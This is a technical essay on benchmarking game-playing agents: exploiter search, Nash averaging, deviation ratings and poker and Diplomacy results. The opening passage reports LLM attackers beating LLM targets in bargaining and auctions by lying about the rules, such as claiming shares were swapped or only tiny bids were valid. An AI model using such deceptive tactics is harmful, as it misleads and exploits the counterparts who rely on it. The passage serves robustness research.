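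The average for GPT-5.2 understates how much it lost when it failed. The two sides' surpluses add up to 40 in an accepted deal, but the averages here add up to 26, which implies that the sides agreed in 13 of the 20 episodes. In those 13, the attacker gained about 60 on average and the target lost about 20. The printed 95% interval, from 25 to 53, fits this pattern. The caption calls it an interval for the attacker's gain from the search, but it is centred on the attacker's surplus after the search.

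Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary hard bargaining, with low opening offers and claims of urgency. Others made false statements about the rules. One attacker told its target that the display had swapped the two shares, which made a terrible offer look generous. In an auction where the item was worth 30 to each bidder, another attacker claimed that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it earned an average of 29.15 out of a possible 30. The target did not fall below its guaranteed payoff of 0, because a losing bidder pays nothing, but it gave up most of what it could have earned.

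Wang, Politi and colleagues then had each target summarise its worst episodes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. In the bargaining game, every target's average against the same attacker rose above 0, to between 1.55 and 9.3. Retrained KataGo networks also did well against the attacker they had already faced, before new adversaries beat them. Repeating the search against the improved target is a more informative test. The paper gives only preliminary evidence from such repeats, in which most targets held up and a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair.

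## Choosing opponents, combining scores and reporting them

Once an exploiter has beaten an agent, the organisers of a benchmark can add it to the opponent pool and test every later agent against it. This takes little extra work because the exploiter is already trained, and it catches agents that repeat a known mistake. But the exploiter learned to beat one particular agent, and after publication it is another fixed opponent. Developers can train against it or keep whichever version of their agent happens to beat it. The results for the retrained KataGo networks show that testing against old exploiters can't replace searching for new exploiters of the agent under test.

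Organisers can also keep some opponents secret, so that nobody can train against them, but this protection weakens as developers submit more agents. A developer who submits fifty versions and keeps the best one has partly fitted the agent to the hidden opponents, even without knowing what they are. Organisers can slow this down by limiting submissions and by releasing only the average score against the hidden opponents until they retire those opponents. In the meantime, outsiders cannot check whether the hidden opponents are any good. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) instead describes its opponents in full. It tests a poker agent against 19 hand-written players that the agent had not met in training, and gives the exact probabilities with which each one acts. Anyone can therefore recompute the results, but the next developer can also train on all 19 players.

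Reporting the full table of results requires no extra games. Readers can use it to look for cycles, find the agent's worst result and apply their own weights. The worst result is also worth reporting separately, with a score measured on new games.

### How the mix of opponents decides the ranking

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players simultaneously move armies around a map of Europe and need one another's support to make progress. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained agents for the version without communication. They tested each agent against six opponents from a reference population. A player no better than these opponents would score about 14%.

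The training method FPPI-1 scored 26.4% against six copies of DipNet, an agent that imitates people, and FPPI-2 scored 19.4%. Against a mixture of 15 agents trained by reinforcement learning, FPPI-1 scored only 9.3% and FPPI-2 scored 17.6%. If an evaluator combines the two tests in a weighted average, the choice of weights determines which method ranks first. FPPI-1 does if the DipNet test gets more than about 54% of the weight, and FPPI-2 does otherwise.

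The mix of opponents can also shift by accident when several entrants submit variations on the same bot. In this invented example, agents X and Y play opponents P, Q and W, and W is weak.

| Agent | Against P | Against Q | Against W | Average | Average with five copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 45% | 95% | 60% | 80% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 70% | 63% | 67% |

Y is ahead in the original pool. Adding four more copies of W puts X ahead by 13 points, although the extra games contain no new information about either agent. X leads only because it is better at beating W, a weak opponent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo ratings have the same problem.

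### Nash averaging

Their remedy is to let the table of results determine the weights. They first convert each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a win rate of 99%. Then they imagine two people who each secretly choose an agent from the table to play on their behalf, and who are paid the log-odds of their agent winning. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, so it has a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, they take the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average result when each opponent counts in proportion to its equilibrium weight:

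$$n_i = \sum_j p^*_j A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the log-odds of agent $i$ beating agent $j$ and $p^*_j$ is the weight on agent $j$.

If one agent has better than even odds against all the others, it gets all the weight, and every agent's Nash average is its result against that one. When there is a cycle, the agents in it share the weight. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have a plain average of 50%, counting a match against oneself as even. Adding a copy of C raises B's plain average to about 62% and lowers A's to about 38%. But the equilibrium splits C's third of the weight between the two copies, and every agent's Nash average stays at zero.

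The same idea works when the agents under test and the opponents are separate groups. One person chooses the agent and the other chooses the hardest mix of opponents for it. For X and Y, the hardest mix is P and Q in equal parts. Against it, X scores 42.5% and Y scores 60%, however many copies of W the pool contains.

This also shows why some researchers dislike the method. W has no effect on the ratings, but someone who expects to meet many opponents like W might want it to count. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls this "adversarial task selection", meaning that the equilibrium may put all its weight on a few hard tasks and none on the rest. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the method takes control of the weights away from the user. The method can have a large effect on results. When they applied it to published scores for 20 players on 54 Atari games,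 the human player tied with the best programs of the time, and they concluded that the benchmark had too many games that suited the programs.

A little noise in one result can also move a lot of weight from one agent to another, so an evaluator should recompute the weights on resampled games to see how stable they are.

### Ratings for games with more players

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, a game may have many equilibria that give different ratings, and finding even one can take too much computation. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by using a weaker kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known distribution, and no player would gain on average by ignoring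 the referee and committing in advance to one fixed choice.

The rating of a choice is what a player would gain by committing to it:

$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\bigl[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the referee's distribution, $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, and $a_{-p}$ is the other players' choices. At an equilibrium, no rating is above zero. The procedure finds the distribution that minimizes the highest rating, fixes the ratings that cannot go any lower, and repeats this for the remaining choices. The result is unique, and ordinary linear programming software can compute it. Adding copies does not change it, and in two-player zero-sum games it equals the Nash average up to a constant.

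Marris and colleagues tested this on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose points if they make the same choice. They filled the pool with players that mixed the three moves in different proportions. With equal weights, the player that always chose rock came first in one pool, and players that favoured scissors came first in another where most players were close to paper. The deviation ratings were equal for all players in both pools, but they changed when the pool contained hardly any scissors, because this removed the cycle and gave paper the advantage.

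They also simulated a developer who uses ratings to decide which agents to keep. The simulation started with eight random policies per player and in each round replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a game that was not zero-sum, only deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, both deviation ratings and equal weights did, so better weights don't always matter for this purpose.

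Another approach treats each opponent or task as a voter that ranks the agents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* discusses a voting rule called Ranked Pairs, under which adding copies of an agent does not change which agent comes first. However, rankings discard the margins of victory, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

### What reweighting cannot detect

No set of weights can reveal a weakness that none of the opponents exploits. In a pool of KataGo, a professional and an amateur, Nash averaging would put all the weight on KataGo, and the table would contain no evidence of the cyclic attack.

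Adding the adversary helps only partly. Suppose KataGo always beats both people, both people always beat the adversary, and the adversary always beats KataGo. KataGo, the professional and the adversary then form a cycle and tie for first place, while the amateur comes last despite beating the adversary every time. The tie shows that something is wrong with KataGo's lead, but the full table shows that the problem is its losses to the adversary.

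Ties can also hide large differences in the worst result. In the earlier table of three agents, A beats B by 0.8, B beats C by 0.8 and C beats A by only 0.2. If the equilibrium is computed directly from these points, the weights are 4/9 on A, 1/9 on B and 4/9 on C, and all three agents have a weighted average of exactly 0. But A's worst loss is 0.2, while B and C each lose 0.8 to one opponent. Similarly, in the rock-paper-scissors variant, the player that used the equilibrium mixture got the same deviation rating as the player that always chose rock. Marris and colleagues defend the tie because both players do equally well against the equilibrium, but the two differ greatly in how exploitable they are.

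### Total winnings or elimination

The Annual Computer Poker Competition has ranked its entrants under two rules. Total bankroll adds up what each agent wins from all the others. Instant run-off removes the agent with the lowest winnings, recalculates the totals among those that remain, and repeats until one is left. The University of Alberta entered a separate agent for each rule, named Hyperborean.TBR and Hyperborean.IRO accordingly.

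The winner can depend on which rule is used. In this invented example, a cautious agent plays close to equilibrium, a greedy agent tries to profit from opponents' mistakes, and a weak agent makes many mistakes. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Agent | Against cautious | Against greedy | Against weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | – | +10 | +50 | +30 |
| Greedy | −10 | – | +200 | +95 |
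| Weak | −50 | −200 | – | −125 |

The greedy agent has the highest total winnings. Instant run-off eliminates the weak agent first, and the greedy agent then loses to the cautious one. PULPO, which won on total winnings in 2010, was a greedy agent in this sense.

Elimination reduces the influence of weak entrants, but copies can still change the winner. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, adding a second copy of C gives A the lowest total. A is eliminated, and B wins by beating both copies of C. Elimination also doesn't test agents against opponents that nobody entered. The winner has done well against the strongest entrants, but they may all have failed to exploit the same weakness in it.

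### The case against relying on exploitability

Every way of combining pool results has this blind spot, but ranking agents by exploitability alone would often be useless in games such as chess, because a strong program with one losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns. Most learned chess and Go programs probably have at least one such line, so exact exploitability, if anyone could compute it, would hardly distinguish between them.

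Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs, and this measure does distinguish the two chess programs. It also distinguishes KataGo's weaknesses, since the passing attack took far less compute than the cyclic one. But the compute an attack takes depends on the method, on luck and on what attackers already know. For example, adapting a successful cyclic attack to a newer network took much less compute than finding the first one. An evaluator should therefore report the compute together with the method and its starting point, and treat the figure as an upper limit on what a better-informed attacker would need.

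A second objection is that a player can be safe and still win very little. In Kuhn poker, Murgoci and colleagues included a "nit" that bets and calls only with the king, like the cautious agent in the worked example, and a "maniac" that bets with the jack and calls with the queen. Averaged over the two seats, an equilibrium player breaks even with both, while a best response to either wins a quarter of a chip per hand.

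Murgoci and colleagues trained an agent, AlphaExploitem, to win some of that money. Before each decision, its network reads a record of the earlier hands against the same opponent. Its training opponents were strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as folding almost every hand. The table gives average winnings in Leduc hold'em, in big blinds per hand, with AlphaExploitem's figures averaged over eight training runs.

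| Opponents | Best response | AlphaExploitem | AlphaExploitem without the record | Equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 used in training | 1.53 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 12 held out | 1.92 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

AlphaExploitem won about 60% of what a best response would have won against the held-out players, compared with 28% for the equilibrium player. Hiding the record of earlier hands cut its winnings by more than half, so most of the gain came from adapting to the opponent. An evaluation based only on exploitability would not measure this adaptation.

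It is less clear how much safety AlphaExploitem gives up for the extra winnings. It came close to breaking even with the equilibrium player in Leduc, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it can compete with strong players. But the nit and the maniac also break even with an equilibrium player in Kuhn, and both are easy to exploit. Almost all the test opponents also kept to one strategy. An opponent could play badly on purpose until AlphaExploitem adapts, then switch to a strategy that beats the adapted play. Testing for this would require an exploiter that treats the whole session as a single game and remembers earlier hands.

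### Between the average and the worst case

The two measures are the ends of a range. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) describes this range with a response function $R$, which specifies the opponent each policy faces. The policy's score is $u(\pi, R(\pi))$. If $R$ always returns the same opponent, the score is an ordinary match result. If $R$ returns a best response, the score is the policy's worst case. Opponents that adapt imperfectly to the agent fall in between, and Davis and colleagues used tree-search programs as such opponents in Leduc hold'em.

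A very simple response function plays a best response with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise picks a random member of the pool. The expected score is

$$S_\lambda(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,A(\pi) + \lambda \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma).$$

In the first section's rock-paper-scissors pool, always-scissors averages +0.70 and loses 1 to a best response, so it scores $0.70 - 1.70\lambda$. The uniform player scores 0 for any $\lambda$. Always-scissors is therefore the better choice only if the chance of meeting an opponent that knows its strategy is below 41%.

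Lanctot and colleagues combine their two measures by subtracting an agent's loss to its worst pool member from its pool average. This gives the same ranking as $\lambda = \tfrac12$, except that it uses the worst pool member in place of a true best response. Shofar scores 135 points and PhasenBott 121, but their order would reverse if the worst opponent had less than 46% of the weight. The pool also has no member that fully exploits PiBot, so the combined score makes PiBot look safer than it is. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on who the agent will play, which is a good reason to publish both measures and not just the combined score.

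### More than two players

Exploitability is less informative when there are three or more players. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and anyone who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1 point. If all three always choose left, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and NashConv is zero, because a player who switched alone would lose 2 points. But if one of them plays with two new players who always choose right, it loses 2 points every round. A player who chooses at random loses at most 1 point per round on average, so the equilibrium policy has a worse guarantee than random play.

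Diplomacy has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthony and colleagues measured exploitability by seating one exploiter with six copies of the agent. They warn that an agent could do well on this test without being strong at the game. For example, the copies might all play moves fixed in advance and unite against any player who departs from those moves. An exploiter would then face six allies, but a single copy seated with six different agents would have no allies, and its fixed moves might be terrible.

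Their results also depended on where the exploiter got its outcome estimates and candidate moves. On every turn, it sampled up to four combinations of orders that the six copies might give, then chose the reply with the best estimated outcome. One exploiter took its estimates from a separately trained network and its candidate moves from an agent that imitates people. Another took its estimates from the victim's own network and considered the victim's moves in addition to the imitation agent's. The table shows their lower bounds on exploitability with four samples. IBR trains each new version against the latest one, and the two FPPI methods train against a mixture of past versions.

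| Training method | Exploiter with independent networks | Exploiter with the victim's networks |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The independent exploiter did best against FPPI-1 by a clear margin, while the better-equipped one did best against FPPI-2, even though FPPI-2 was the strongest of the three in direct play. These figures come from one trained agent per method, so another run might change the order. Anthony and colleagues also found that the independent exploiter became less successful as training went on, while the strongest exploit they could find hardly changed, so someone who had used only the independent exploiter would have reported steady progress in robustness.

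### A reporting protocol

A useful report gives readers enough detail to repeat the search, extend it or disagree with it. The table shows an example for an invented agent in a symmetric two-player board game without draws. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Version 3.1, frozen, 800 visits per move |
| Pool | 3 scripted bots, 5 rival agents, 2 earlier versions and 2 old exploiters, all with version numbers and settings; 4 secret opponents |
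| Full table | 1,000 games for every pairing, half from each seat |
| Pool average | 81%, with equal weights |
| Worst pool member | A rival agent; version 3.1 won 53% of 2,000 fresh games (51% to 55%) |
| Exploiter method | 5 runs of PPO from scratch; 5 runs with tree search, starting from a copy of the agent |
| Access | PPO saw only its own games; tree search could query the agent's move probabilities in any position |
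| Compute | 20 GPU-days per run, 200 in total, or 20% of the agent's training compute |
| All runs | 3 of 10 exploiters won more than half their games; the report lists all ten win rates |
| Best exploiter | Won 62% of 2,000 fresh games (60% to 64%) |
| Check on the search | Found planted weaknesses that took four particular moves to reach, missed those that took six |
| Not searched | Other visit counts, exploiters that start from human play, runs longer than 20 GPU-days |

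The best exploiter's result implies that the agent's exploitability is at least about 0.10. The pool results alone could not have shown this, because the agent beat every member of the pool.

If all ten exploiters had failed, the accurate entry would be "no successful exploiter found", with the method and budget, rather than an exploitability of zero. An exploiter that loses all of 1,000 test games has a true win rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound accounts for luck in that exploiter's games, but not for the chance that a different exploiter would have won.

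The protocol tests one frozen agent, so to claim that a training method produces robust agents, a developer would have to train several agents with different random seeds and repeat the search against each. In a game with more than two players, the report should also state how many seats the exploiters controlled and whether they could work together.
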